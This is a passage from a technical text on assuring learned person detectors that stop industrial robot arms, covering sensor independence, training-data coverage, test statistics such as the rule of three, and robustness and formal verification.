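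Two channels are independent if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Separate sensors, power supplies, computers and connections to the brakes help. The channels should preferably also measure different physical quantities, so that the same dust, glare or clothing does not cause both to fail. Even then they can share a blind spot, for instance if both design teams assumed that nobody would kneel behind the arm.

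The fallback motion detector that Kurzidem and colleagues added to the example cell only partly meets these conditions, because it uses images and depth data from the same three ceiling cameras. The table covers some likely causes of a miss.

| Situation | Learned detector | Motion detection |
|---|---|---|
| A worker walks past in a fire protection suit | May miss | Should detect |
| A worker crawls across the floor | May miss | Should detect |
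| A worker kneels and keeps still | May miss | Misses |
| Glare or dirt affects all three cameras | Misses | Probably misses |
| A stack of pallets hides the worker from all three cameras | Misses | Misses |
| The detector labels a worker "vehicle" | Reports a vehicle | Detects movement, but the arm may ignore it |

The fallback thus helps with unusual clothing as well as odd poses, but not when the cause lies in the cameras.

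A simple rule would reduce the problem with motionless workers. Workers have to move to enter the cell, so the arm could stop at the first sign of movement and stay stopped until someone outside has checked the cell and pressed a reset button. This would not protect a technician who is already inside when the system starts up.

The problem in the last row of the table is harder to fix because vehicles move too. If any movement stops the arm, it stops for every vehicle, and the detector offers little advantage over a scanner. If the software ignores movement wherever the detector reports a vehicle, the fallback no longer protects a worker mislabeled as a vehicle, only people whom the detector has mistaken for background.

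Adding more methods that use the same images does little to change this. The Safety Net in Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* combines object and body-part detection, depth analysis, motion analysis and a check for unfamiliar input, all using one multi-camera system. These methods probably fail on different poses and clothes, but a problem with the shared lenses could affect them all.

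A sensor that measures something different from the learned detector's input would be more independent. Himmelsbach and colleagues tried thermal cameras, which detected a person at up to 4 metres. These cameras should also detect a person who keeps still, because the body stays warm. Clothing weakens the signal, though, so a heavy protective suit might hide the wearer from both the thermal camera and the learned detector.

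They also considered weighing whatever stands on the floor, and estimated that a worker puts 25 to 60 kg on each foot and a vehicle puts 50 to 200 kg on each wheel. These ranges overlap, and the overlap grows when a worker walks, because each step puts their full weight on one foot.

A human supervisor is not a dependable second channel either. TR 5469 warns that people who oversee a system sometimes fail to reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, a driver who does not know the road is icy cannot see why the car is driving so carefully and takes over.

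### The dispute over learned safety functions

Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today that AI should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker. Nobody fully knows how a learned system will behave in every situation, and new situations arise constantly in a warehouse, such as a misplaced ladder or a worker who can't hear because of headphones. The protective layer should therefore follow defined rules that engineers can verify, and work even when the learned navigation has completely misread its surroundings. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer of the robot maker Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot safety is a survival skill not a perk*, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

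Pilz, a safety equipment maker, raised a related objection in an interview with Computer & Automation. The company said that every reaction of a safety system needs a justification, but nobody can fully trace how a complex AI system reaches its decisions.

An engineer can calculate a stop circuit's failure rate from data on its parts, while a detector's failure rate depends on the workplace. David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics, the parent of the robot maker Universal Robots, described the contrast differently, telling Automation World that safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. His version is less convincing because every performance level is also a probability.

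Verifiable rules also have blind spots, as Bearman's bear repellent case illustrates. A scanner that covers only one horizontal plane follows clear rules but can still miss someone lying on the floor. The case for keeping safety functions conventional is that engineers can find such gaps by reading the specification.

Advocates of learned detection start from the drawbacks of the alternatives. Kurzidem and colleagues note that conventional safeguards often make robots run much slower than they could. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that the monitored area often extends into walkways and driveways, where passing vehicles cause needless stops.

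Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype meant to avoid these stops. The arm runs at full speed when people are in the outermost of three zones, slows when someone enters the middle zone and stops when they reach the inner one. Vehicles do not affect its speed. Pilz sees the same benefit and describes AI that distinguishes people from vehicles in point clouds, without camera images. Fraunhofer IKS nevertheless calls the safety of AI components an open issue and is asking certification bodies for their views.

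Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people and stop a machine, with certification for safety integrity level (SIL) 1. SIL 1 allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in 100,000, the same range as performance levels (PL) b and c together. So a learned component can be certified for a safety function, at least for modest risks. SIL 1 would not be enough for a robot function that needs PL d, and the announcement does not include a missed-detection rate.

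In the example cell, much of the dispute depends on how close the vehicles have to pass. If the plant can reroute them so they always stay more than 1.47 metres from the arm, a scanner never needs to stop the arm for a vehicle, and no system has to distinguish vehicles from people. Learned software could still plan the arm's work around the traffic, at level C.

If the vehicles must come closer, the plant could identify the vehicles instead of the people. Himmelsbach and colleagues mention stickers, QR codes and vehicles that transmit their position by radio. The arm would then stop for everything except a known vehicle in a known place. A dirty sticker or a lost signal would stop the arm unnecessarily and reduce production, whereas a learned detector that misses a worker can lead to an injury. The exception would have to fit the vehicle's outline tightly, or it would also cover a worker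 walking beside it. A worker riding on top would still need separate protection.

Himmelsbach and colleagues preferred sensors that work without a vehicle-tracking system, because small firms rarely have one. That is reasonable for a workshop with one cobot and changing suppliers, but a plant that owns its vehicles and already runs a navigation system for them has much less reason to let a learned detector decide alone.

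## Specifying, collecting and checking the training data

Nobody can write an exact specification of what a person looks like, so the detector's training images serve as the specification. If all the images show workers in ordinary clothes, a written requirement to stop for people in heat suits has no effect on the detector.

Kurzidem and colleagues therefore recommend working through every entry of the ODD when collecting images. Reviewers can then check the data set for gaps and contradictions, as they would any other specification.

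### From the ODD to data requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) asks developers to set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. For the example cell, they could look like this (the limits are invented):

| Quality | Data requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images match what the ceiling cameras in the plant record | Same camera model, height within 20 cm, angle within 5 degrees |
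| Completeness | The images cover the conditions in the ODD | Every pair of conditions occurs with at least ten different people |
| Balance | Rare situations are common enough to affect training | At least 15% of the people are kneeling, crawling or lying |
| Accuracy of labels | Each worker has a separate box around all visible body parts, even next to a vehicle | An audit finds errors in fewer than 1% of boxes |

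Meeting such requirements can take more data than anyone has collected. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a car's stop-sign detector. One requirement is that the data include images of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The levels listed for these six features give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 types of sign in the original collection, which had only about 52,000 images. Some combinations cannot occur, so the real shortfall is smaller.

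The images also came from Germany, while the car was meant for British roads. Hawkins removed the signs that Britain does not use and accepted the difference in cameras because their performance was comparable and their resolution was the same. A plant that reuses images from another hall would have to make similar decisions and record the reasons.

Balance can conflict with representativeness. If 1% of the people in a hall crouch, a training set with the same share contains few examples of crouching people, so the team may raise the share to 15%. But a test set with 15% crouching people would give the wrong overall miss rate for that hall. Hawkins therefore wants balanced data for development but not for verification. The team can also measure the miss rate of each group separately and weight the results by how common each group is in the hall.

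*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) puts the checks in a fixed order, in line with guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA. The team first checks whether the data reflect how often each condition occurs, then whether all combinations of conditions are present. If the team checked the combinations first, any data added later to correct the frequencies would change the combinations and invalidate that check. Filling in missing combinations also changes the frequencies, so a careful team would repeat the first check at the end.

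### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008) sorts data quality into fifteen characteristics, such as accuracy, completeness and consistency. It covers data stored in a structured format, such as a personnel database. A database with no empty fields can still lack examples of crouching workers.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2 (ISO, 2024) adds nine characteristics to that list for machine learning, including balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness. Each requirement must have acceptance criteria, but the organisation chooses which characteristics to measure, and the criteria may be qualitative. A plant could therefore follow the standard with a criterion such as "enough crouching workers". A numerical criterion is better for a safety function because an assessor can check it. ISO/IEC 5259-3 (ISO, 2024) adds requirements for managing data quality.

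ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety in more detail. According to Hawkins, it requires developers to plan the whole life of a data set, look for shortcomings in the data that could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. For the example cell, a reviewer should be able to start from the hazard of the worker with the box and find the images collected because of it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the data set properties named in ISO/PAS 8800, including independence between data sets. But ISO (2024) wrote ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, so robot developers can only borrow from it.

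### A coverage plan

A coverage plan lists the conditions from the ODD that could affect the detector, divides each into levels, and states how much data to collect for each combination. A modest plan for the example cell could use these four factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Lighting (4) | Daylight, lamps only, low sun, half the lamps off |
| Pose (5) | Walking, bending, kneeling, crawling, lying |
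| Clothing (6) | Work clothes, dark clothes, white overalls, hooded jacket, reflective strips, full protective suit |
| Occlusion (3) | Whole body visible, up to half hidden, more than half hidden |

These make 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 360 combinations. No formula gives the number of training images a detector needs for each, but the number of test encounters can be calculated.

If the detector misses no one in N independent trials of one combination, one can be 95% confident that its true miss rate for that combination is below about 3/N. This is called the rule of three. With a miss rate of p, the probability of N trials without a miss is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

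Showing that the miss rate is under 1% in one combination therefore takes about 300 encounters without a miss, and showing it for all 360 combinations takes 108,000. At one minute per encounter, that is 1,800 hours, or 225 eight-hour days. If the detector misses one person, that combination needs about 470 encounters instead.

Even a good detector, with a true miss rate of 0.1%, has a 26% chance of missing at least one person in 300 encounters, so about 93 of the 360 combinations would need more encounters. A detector that misses 1% of people in every combination would, by chance, get through 300 encounters without a miss in about 18 of the combinations.

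The 1% target is only for finding weak spots. It is far looser than the limit of one failed stop in 3 million approaches, and showing that the robot meets that limit requires other evidence.

All these figures assume independent encounters. Someone who spends ten seconds near the arm appears in 750 images, at 25 images a second from three cameras, but this is still one encounter. Repeated encounters with the same person are not fully independent either. If ten workers each walk through the cell 30 times, a common approximation for the effective number of encounters is

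N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of encounters per worker and ρ is how strongly the results for one worker resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With N = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 encounters count as about 77, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 4%. Thirty workers with ten encounters each would count as about 158. It is better to film more people than to film the same people for longer.

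### What covering only pairs gives up

Few plants can stage 108,000 encounters. Software testers often use only enough combinations to cover every pair of conditions at least once, for example kneeling with low sun and kneeling with a protective suit. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) applies this rule to test images. The plan above needs at least 30 combinations, because the six kinds of clothing and five poses form 30 pairs. If the team chooses them well, 30 combinations also cover every other pair, which cuts the number of encounters to 9,000.

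The shorter plan leaves out 330 of the 360 combinations, so each pair of pose and clothing occurs with only one lighting condition and one degree of occlusion. If the kneeling worker in a protective suit appears fully visible in daylight, nobody tests the same worker half hidden behind a box. The conditions can form 342 groups of three, such as kneeling, protective suit and half hidden, and the remaining 30 combinations can cover at most 120 of them.

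*TestifAI* (2026) explains that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption may be wrong for a detector that handles a strange pose or an unusual suit but fails when both occur in poor light.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured the loss for a different task. They asked four models questions about photographs, damaging both the photograph and the wording. Each was damaged in five ways at four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question, and they tested them all. Some questions were answered correctly under every change made alone but incorrectly under at least one combination. Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of factors found, on average, only 51% to 57% of these questions, depending on the model.

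With the same number of tests, starting with the strongest damage found 61% to 68%, and starting where other models had failed found 66% to 80%. These percentages do not apply to person detection, where the conditions and errors are different. But the last result suggests that a sensible compromise for the example cell would be covering the 30 combinations first, then adding perhaps 20 that earlier detectors failed on or that came up in the hazard analysis. At 300 encounters per combination, this makes 15,000 encounters, or 250 hours of filming at one minute per encounter.

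### Checking the data

The team should separate training and test data by person, day and site. Abbaspour and colleagues say that a common mistake is to split consecutive video frames between the two sets. Two frames a twenty-fifth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector can do well on the second just because it trained on the first. They also describe research on mapping software for cars, which performed significantly worse once the test locations were no longer in the training data. Software that compares image fingerprints can help find near-duplicates.

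Munasinghe and colleagues, for example, labelled 218 laser scans of a robot cell, taken at one per second, so their data cover less than four minutes in one cell. They set aside 30% of the same data for testing. The 99% accuracy of their better network on people is therefore good evidence for that cell but weak evidence for another. They also ran the networks live, with more people and a different robot, and were satisfied with the results, but they report no measurements from these runs.

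Results should be broken down by group and include the number of encounters for each. If a robot misses no one in 12 encounters with people in protective suits, its true miss rate for that group could still be 22%.

Hawkins proposes training the annotators and inspecting random samples of their labels. If 300 randomly chosen boxes contain no error, the rule of three puts the error rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. But checking existing boxes won't reveal workers the annotators missed, so someone also has to search whole images, preferably a person from outside the annotation team who doesn't share its habits. The sample should also include extra images of half-hidden people, because a random sample consists mostly of easy cases.

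False cues are harder to find. A table of labels against recording conditions would show that the team had filmed all the vehicles at night. To look for less obvious cues, the team can black out every worker and vehicle with patches of the same size and train a simple network to guess what each patch covers. If it guesses much better than chance, something in the background predicts the label. The team can then film workers and vehicles in front of the same backgrounds and check whether the detector still tells them apart.

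Finally, the team should compare its data with recordings made in the plant before the detector controls anything. If the training plan assumed that 5% of people crouch and the recordings show 30%, the plan is wrong. The detector must not select these recordings. If the system saves an image only when it detects a person, the people it misses never enter the log, so they look rarer than they are. Saving images at random times avoids this.

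### Filling the gaps

Targeted collection is usually the best remedy. Kurzidem and colleagues look for scenes in which typical detectors perform poorly, add such scenes to the data and test again. This works only if they keep some recordings out of this process, because a test set used to guide every round of improvement gradually becomes part of the training.

Reweighting existing images costs less than collecting new ones. If 1% of the people in the training images crouch but 30% do so in the plant, each crouching example can be given a weight of 30 and each upright one a weight of about 0.71. This corrects the mix but adds no information. With 1,000 people, ten of them crouching, the reweighted data are statistically worth only about 105 equally weighted examples. The detector may also memorise the ten crouching examples. Reweighting cannot help if nobody in the data crouches.

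Some scenes, such as a worker reaching past a fast arm, are too dangerous to record live. The team can stage them with the arm switched off. But if the arm is still in every image of a person close to it, the detector may learn that a stationary arm means a person is near. It could then miss people next to a moving arm, which is the only time a miss can lead to a collision. The team should therefore also film the empty cell with the arm off, and the moving arm with people behind a transparent barrier or with a realistic dummy within its reach.

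### Synthetic images of people at work

A simulator can place a virtual worker next to a moving arm without endangering anyone, and it labels every image automatically. But detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this to differences in the objects' appearance, the surroundings, the sensor, the background and the arrangement of the scene.

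Basile, Sprute and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR-Compliant Person Recognition in Industrial Environments Using MEMS-LiDAR and Hybrid Data*, measured the effect on recognizing people in a factory. Their laser sensor records a cloud of points instead of a picture. The real training scans came from the grounds of their institute and the synthetic ones from a driving simulator. They trained the same kind of network on four mixtures of 2,100 scans each and tested it on about 230 real scans of a factory entrance that was not in any of the training data.

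| Synthetic share | Real share | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.45 |

Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A report counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one well enough, so 0.54 does not mean that the detector missed 46% of the people. In one scene with six people nearby, the network trained on the even mixture found four, and the one trained only on real scans found two. The one trained only on synthetic data found none, although another network had a lower overall score.

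The low score for real data is weak evidence about real data in general. Basile and colleagues suspect that the cause was a lack of variety, because they had recorded from a single viewpoint and with few crowded scenes, while the simulated scenes contained three to ten people. More varied real recordings might have done as well as the mixture. Basile and colleagues also trained only one network per mixture and tested at one site, so the difference between 0.45 and 0.54 may be partly chance. They call the best result insufficient for industrial use and expect recordings from the actual workplace to improve it.

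Mixing synthetic and real images also helped in studies of construction sites. *ISC-Perception* (2025) trained detectors to find steel parts and human workers, and the detector trained on a mix of simulated, rendered and real images did best. *Synthesizing Reality* (2025) reports that earlier researchers used workers drawn in 3D software to halve the number of real images they needed and improve performance by 16%. The drawn workers still differed noticeably from real ones.

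Synthetic images are therefore useful for training, particularly for rare or dangerous scenes, but a miss rate measured on them is not a miss rate for real people. Hawkins uses altered images for verification where real ones are unavailable, for example by adding artificial haze. The sign detector met its target up to a haze level of 0.5. Someone has to establish how much real fog that level corresponds to before anyone relies on such a result. A failure on a synthetic image is still a good reason to stage the same scene with real people.

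### A data pipeline that starts from hazards

In March 2026, Odinokov and Yavorskiy of the company SafePi.ai proposed choosing synthetic data by hazard instead of varying images at random. Their pipeline has five steps, shown here with suggested entries for the example cell:

| Step | Entry for the example cell |
|---|---|
| List everything that needs protection | A worker's head |
| List how each item could be exposed to harm | The moving arm can reach the head |
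| Describe a chain of events | A large box hides the worker, and the detector reports an empty floor |
| Simulate the scene with many variations and label it | Thousands of images with different boxes, angles and lights, labelled "person too close" |
| Train the learned component further on these data | The detector trains on partly hidden workers |

Odinokov and Yavorskiy illustrate the steps with a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must place objects at least 10 centimetres from the edge of a table so that they do not fall on a child. They report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the pipeline reduces misses or injuries, or that it works better than random variation. The example also needs less learning than it seems to, because a conventional program can check the distance once the robot knows where the object and the edge are.

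The idea is still useful because it links each group of images to a hazard, which is the kind of traceability ISO/PAS 8800 requires. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also want regulators to inspect the list of hazards and the quality of the simulation, and they suggest using the same data sets for training and safety tests. Reusing the data this way is a bad idea because a detector could learn the simulator's quirks, such as unnaturally sharp edges around people, and rely on them to pass the test. The test needs separate data, including real recordings.

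### Unknown situations and filmed workers

Nobody can deliberately collect examples of a situation that nobody has thought of, but long recordings in the plant can indicate how common such situations are. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 40 kinds turned up once each in 2,000 recorded encounters, the estimate is that about 2% of future encounters will be of a kind not yet seen. It depends on how finely the team sorts situations into kinds, assumes that the plant does not change, and does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

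Recording in the plant also means filming people at work. Basile and colleagues note that camera-based detection often violates privacy rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Their laser sensor records body shapes but no faces, so workers are less likely to be identified. It also records no colour, so a team that chooses it has to show that shape alone is enough to tell a kneeling worker from a loaded vehicle.

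Blurring faces in camera images is an obvious precaution, but it can create another false cue. If every person in the training images has a blurred face, the detector may learn to rely on the blur, which will be missing from live images. The team can test for this by comparing the detector's results on blurred and unblurred images of volunteers.

Workers may feel unable to refuse when their employer asks for consent to film them. Refusals may also bias the data. If most of the night shift declines, for example, the data will contain few people in poor light, and the detector may protect those workers less well than their colleagues. Paid volunteers can fill part of the gap by doing the night shift's tasks in the same hall. Complete anonymity would also be a problem, because the team has to know which images show the same person to avoid using that person in both the training and the test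 data. A code number for each worker is enough for this, with the list of names stored separately.

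## Testing a learned person detector against a safety target

Kurzidem and colleagues tested the detector in the example cell on 2,520 of their own frames (single video images), in which annotators had marked 7,532 people. The detector missed 1,897 of them, a missed-detection rate of 0.2518. The researchers had chosen difficult material, including hidden and fully covered people, so the rate in an ordinary shift would probably be lower, but nobody has published a figure for that.

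The target was PL b, or fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous failures per hour, so a detector that misses every fourth person is nowhere near it. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore proposed combining several frames. Their formula fits an arm that stops as soon as the detector finds the worker in any one of n frames. The worker then goes unnoticed only if the detector misses them in all n, which has a probability of

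0.2518ⁿ,

provided that the misses are independent. This comes to about 16 in a million for eight frames and 4 in a million for nine. Since 4 in a million is less than 1 in 100,000, they concluded that nine frames would be enough.

They add that this works only if the frames are statistically independent, which they also describe as having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. The detector does not meet that condition. Directly below the calculation, the paper shows two examples of functional insufficiencies, one with a person tying a shoe and one with a person behind a box. The nine frames are best read as illustrating what combining frames could achieve if a detector's errors were purely random.

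The result is also sensitive to the test material. A slightly larger share of half-hidden workers could raise the rate from 25.2% to above 27.8%, and nine frames would then no longer be enough.

### From entries to hours

The 4 in a million is a chance per entry into the cell, so one has to multiply it by the number of entries per hour before comparing it with PL b. With ten entries an hour and independent misses, the results are:

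| Frames | Overlooked entries | Dangerous failures per hour | PL b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 in a million | 4.1 in 100,000 | Not met |
| 10 | 1.02 in a million | 1.02 in 100,000 | Narrowly not met |
| 11 | 0.26 in a million | 0.26 in 100,000 | Met |

Nine frames meet PL b only if no more than two people an hour enter the cell. Eleven frames would also meet it at 30 entries an hour, the rate on which the limit of 1 failed stop in 3 million approaches is based.

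Counting entries still leaves out the risk to people who stay in the cell. Suppose a technician works beside the stopped arm for ten minutes, and the arm restarts whenever the detector finds nobody in nine consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector processes 18,000 frames in that time. Even if its misses are independent, there is about a 5% chance that it misses the technician nine times in a row and the arm starts moving. Requiring someone to press a reset button outside the cell before the arm restarts would remove this risk, while requiring one or two more consecutive frames would only reduce it.

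### Misses that repeat

Consecutive frames are rarely independent. At 30 frames a second, a walking worker moves about 5 centimetres from one frame to the next, so whatever hid the worker in the first frame usually hides them in the second.

Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in every frame, perhaps because they wear a heat suit, and its misses among the other 99% are independent. If its overall rate per frame is still 0.2518, its rate for those others must be 0.2442, and the chance of overlooking a person in all n frames is

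0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2442ⁿ.

| Frames | All misses independent | 1% of people always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.18% | 25.18% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 2.44% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 1.09% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 1.0003% |
| 30 | Practically zero | 1.00% |

The chance of missing a person who enters never falls below 1%, however many frames the software uses. At that chance and ten entries an hour, the detector would miss someone every ten hours on average, a rate 10,000 times the limit for PL b. The test result of 0.2518 fits either column, because a per-frame rate doesn't show which misses belong to the same person.

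Developers can check for this if they keep the frames in their original order. Among the frames in which the detector missed a worker, they measure the share in which it also missed the same worker in the next frame. If misses were independent, that share would be about 25%. If it is 90%, and each result depends only on the one before, the chance of nine misses in a row is 0.2518 × 0.9⁸, or about 11%. Getting the chance of missing the worker in every frame below 1 in 100,000 would take 98 frames, during which the worker would walk more than 5 metres.

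Three cameras could help more than additional frames from one camera, but the published count doesn't show how often all three missed the same worker at the same moment. It treats each marked person in each frame separately.

### The cost of waiting

At 30 frames a second, nine frames take 0.3 seconds, which increases the protective separation distance in the earlier example by 0.78 metres, from 1.47 to 2.25 metres. Eleven frames would add 0.95 metres.

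The arm would usually stop well before the ninth frame, because the detector would find an average worker after one or two frames. The distance still has to allow for all nine, since the calculation counts a detection in the ninth frame as a success. If a team counts nine chances to detect a worker but leaves room for only two, the arm could reach the worker before the detector has had the other seven.

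Stopping on a single detection also makes false alarms more common. Suppose the detector mistakes a vehicle for a person in 1% of frames, independently, and each vehicle spends ten seconds (300 frames) near the arm. Each vehicle would then have a 95% chance of causing at least one false alarm, so the arm would stop for nearly every vehicle and the detector would bring almost no benefit. Kurzidem and colleagues do not report how many false alarms occurred, so the effect in their cell is unknown.

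The usual remedy is to require several detections before the arm stops. Requiring three detections within nine frames, instead of one, raises the chance of missing a worker from 4 in a million to 1.4 in 1,000. Extending the window to 14 frames brings that chance back below 1 in 100,000. The arm would then stop for only about 2% of vehicles, but the longer wait adds 1.21 metres to the separation distance.

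### How much testing would prove the target

Testers can avoid assumptions about frames by counting entries. They let people walk into the cell in many different ways and record whether the arm stops in time. By the rule of three, the following amounts of testing without a single failure support each claim with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Testing without a failure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 entries | 3,000 entries | 50 hours at one entry a minute |
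| At most 1 in 100,000 entries | 300,000 entries | 5,000 hours |
| At most 1 in 3 million entries | 9 million entries | 150,000 hours |
| Upper limit of PL b | 300,000 hours of operation | 34 years for one robot |
| Upper limit of PL d | 3 million hours of operation | 342 years for one robot |

The entries have to be independent, so having the same few colleagues enter repeatedly for 50 hours would not prove the first claim. The operating hours also have to include normal traffic, because the detector cannot miss anyone in an hour when nobody enters.

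A manufacturer with 100 robots in the field could collect 3 million hours in about three and a half years. Those hours would count for a new customer only if the plants resembled the customer's and every robot ran the same software throughout. Retraining the detector in the second year would restart the count, unless the manufacturer could show that the new version was at least as good in every relevant situation.

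A robot that meets the target can also fail such a test by chance. If its true failure rate is one in 10 million hours, a tenth of the PL d limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours.

Direct testing before installation can therefore support a claim of about 1 in 1,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000 with a very large effort. Kurzidem and colleagues also consider it infeasible to rely on measured performance alone, and want additional evidence about properties such as robustness.

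### Why average precision hides dangerous errors

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision, but Kurzidem and colleagues consider such aggregated scores unsuitable for safety because they obscure dangerous errors.

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 people. Detector A finds 90 of them, raises no false alarms and gives the other ten no score, so its average precision is 0.90. Detector B finds all 100 but also reports 25 people who aren't there, spread evenly over its range of scores. About 80% of its reports are correct at any threshold, so its average precision is about 0.80. A scores higher on average precision, the usual measure, even though it could let the arm run into one person in ten, while B's errors would only stop the arm too often.

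Mean average precision can hide poor detection of people even more than average precision does, because it averages over the classes. A detector that scores 0.99 for vehicles and 0.81 for people gets 0.90 overall. Both measures also combine results across all thresholds, although the robot uses only one, and they give a worker at the far end of the hall the same weight as one beside the arm. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend using absolute numbers of misses and false alarms instead.

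Overall accuracy has a similar problem. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, built a camera system that recognises faces and decides who may enter a dangerous area. Its best version was 97% accurate. Letting an unauthorised person in is dangerous, while refusing an authorised one is only a nuisance, and the 3% of errors could be almost any mixture of the two. They tested the system on a small group of people in one controlled setting, and warn that this limits how far the result generalises.

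### Results for the worst group

Separate results for each group of people are probably the most useful addition to an overall rate. They could overturn the conclusion that nine frames are enough.

Suppose 1,000 of the 7,532 marked people were carrying large boxes and the detector missed 800 of them. Its miss rate for everyone else would be 17%. Over nine independent frames, the detector would very rarely miss someone in that larger group every time, but it would still have a 0.8⁹, or 13%, chance of missing a worker with a box in all nine. It would overlook 1.8% of all the people in the test set, more than 4,000 times the share calculated from the average miss rate.

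Limiting the miss rate for the worst group is also useful because the limit holds for any mix of the groups. If the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 people in every group, it misses at most 1 in 1,000 overall, whether 1% of the workers crouch or 30% do. This prevents much of the harm that unrepresentative test data can cause, but it doesn't protect people who fit none of the groups or who belong to a subgroup that the detector misses more often.

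The number of entries needed grows faster than the number of groups tested. If testers set a 95% limit for each of 20 groups, at least one limit may well be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 20 at once, they can use a 99.75% limit for each group. Supporting a claimed miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 then takes about 6,000 entries per group without a miss, instead of 3,000.

### Small changes to the image

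A robustness test changes an image slightly and checks whether the detector still finds the same people. Testers can run it on unlabelled recordings from the plant, because they only need to compare the detector's output before and after the change.

Kurzidem and colleagues give the example criterion that, for all clear images, noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 may cause no more than 0.01% new errors. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixel values. The criterion is hard to use without knowing the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to one value in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so no change would be small enough to count. If the limit is meant as an average per value, it allows about one value in four to change by the smallest step, which is much less than the noise of a typical camera in poor light. A better limit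 would be the measured noise of the installed cameras at the lowest light level in the ODD.

Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent images without a new error. This is feasible because a computer can generate the noise, but the images must come from different scenes to be independent. Adding 30,000 noise patterns to the same photograph would mostly test the detector on that one scene.

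IFA's *Robustness assessment of deep neural networks* describes disturbances ranging from fine noise that affects neighbouring pixels separately to large changes that alter the meaning of the image. Passing a test with fine noise provides very little evidence that a detector can handle large changes. A detector that tolerates noise perfectly may still miss a worker when a box covers their chest.

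IFA also links a network's ability to cope with new situations to its performance near the boundary of the ODD. A tester can check this performance by dimming the hall in steps until the detector starts to miss people. If the ODD allows light levels down to 300 lux and the detector first misses a worker at 290, it meets the requirement with almost no margin, and one ageing lamp could cause a miss. Where an image is truly ambiguous, IFA recommends changes to the whole system, such as additional sensors.

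### Mathematical proofs about a network

Robustness tests cover only some of the possible changes to the input. Formal verification aims to prove that no change within a given limit can alter the detector's output.

Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which could be the brightness at two points of an image. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = 2h₁ − h₂,

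and reports a person if the score is above zero. An image with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3 gives h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.1 and a score of 0.9, so the network finds the person.

If each input can change by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. This calculation covers infinitely many images, which no test could do.

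If the inputs may change by 0.2, the same method puts h₁ at no less than 0.1 and h₂ at no more than 0.5, which gives the score a lower limit of −0.3. The proof fails even though the network is still correct. The lowest possible score is 0.1, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 1.0, and x₁ can't be both at once. Exact methods avoid this mistake by treating each combination of active and inactive units separately. Each added unit can double the number of combinations, so 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰. Efficient methods skip most of them, but the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method stays fast for every large network.

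The greater difficulty for a person detector is deciding what to prove. The calculation shows that the network's output stays the same for images close to a particular one. If the detector misses a worker with a box in one image, a proof of robustness would confirm that it also misses the worker in all slightly different images. Proving that it finds every worker would require a mathematical description of all images that contain one, and nobody can write that description.

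Verification is much more useful for a small learned component with a few well-defined inputs. Suppose a network sets the arm's speed from the distance to the nearest person and that person's walking speed. Engineers could try to prove that it commands a standstill at every distance below 0.64 metres and every walking speed in the ODD. The proof would cover all these inputs, not just those close to a few examples, but it would still depend on another component measuring the distance correctly.

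### Simulation, injected faults and trials in the plant

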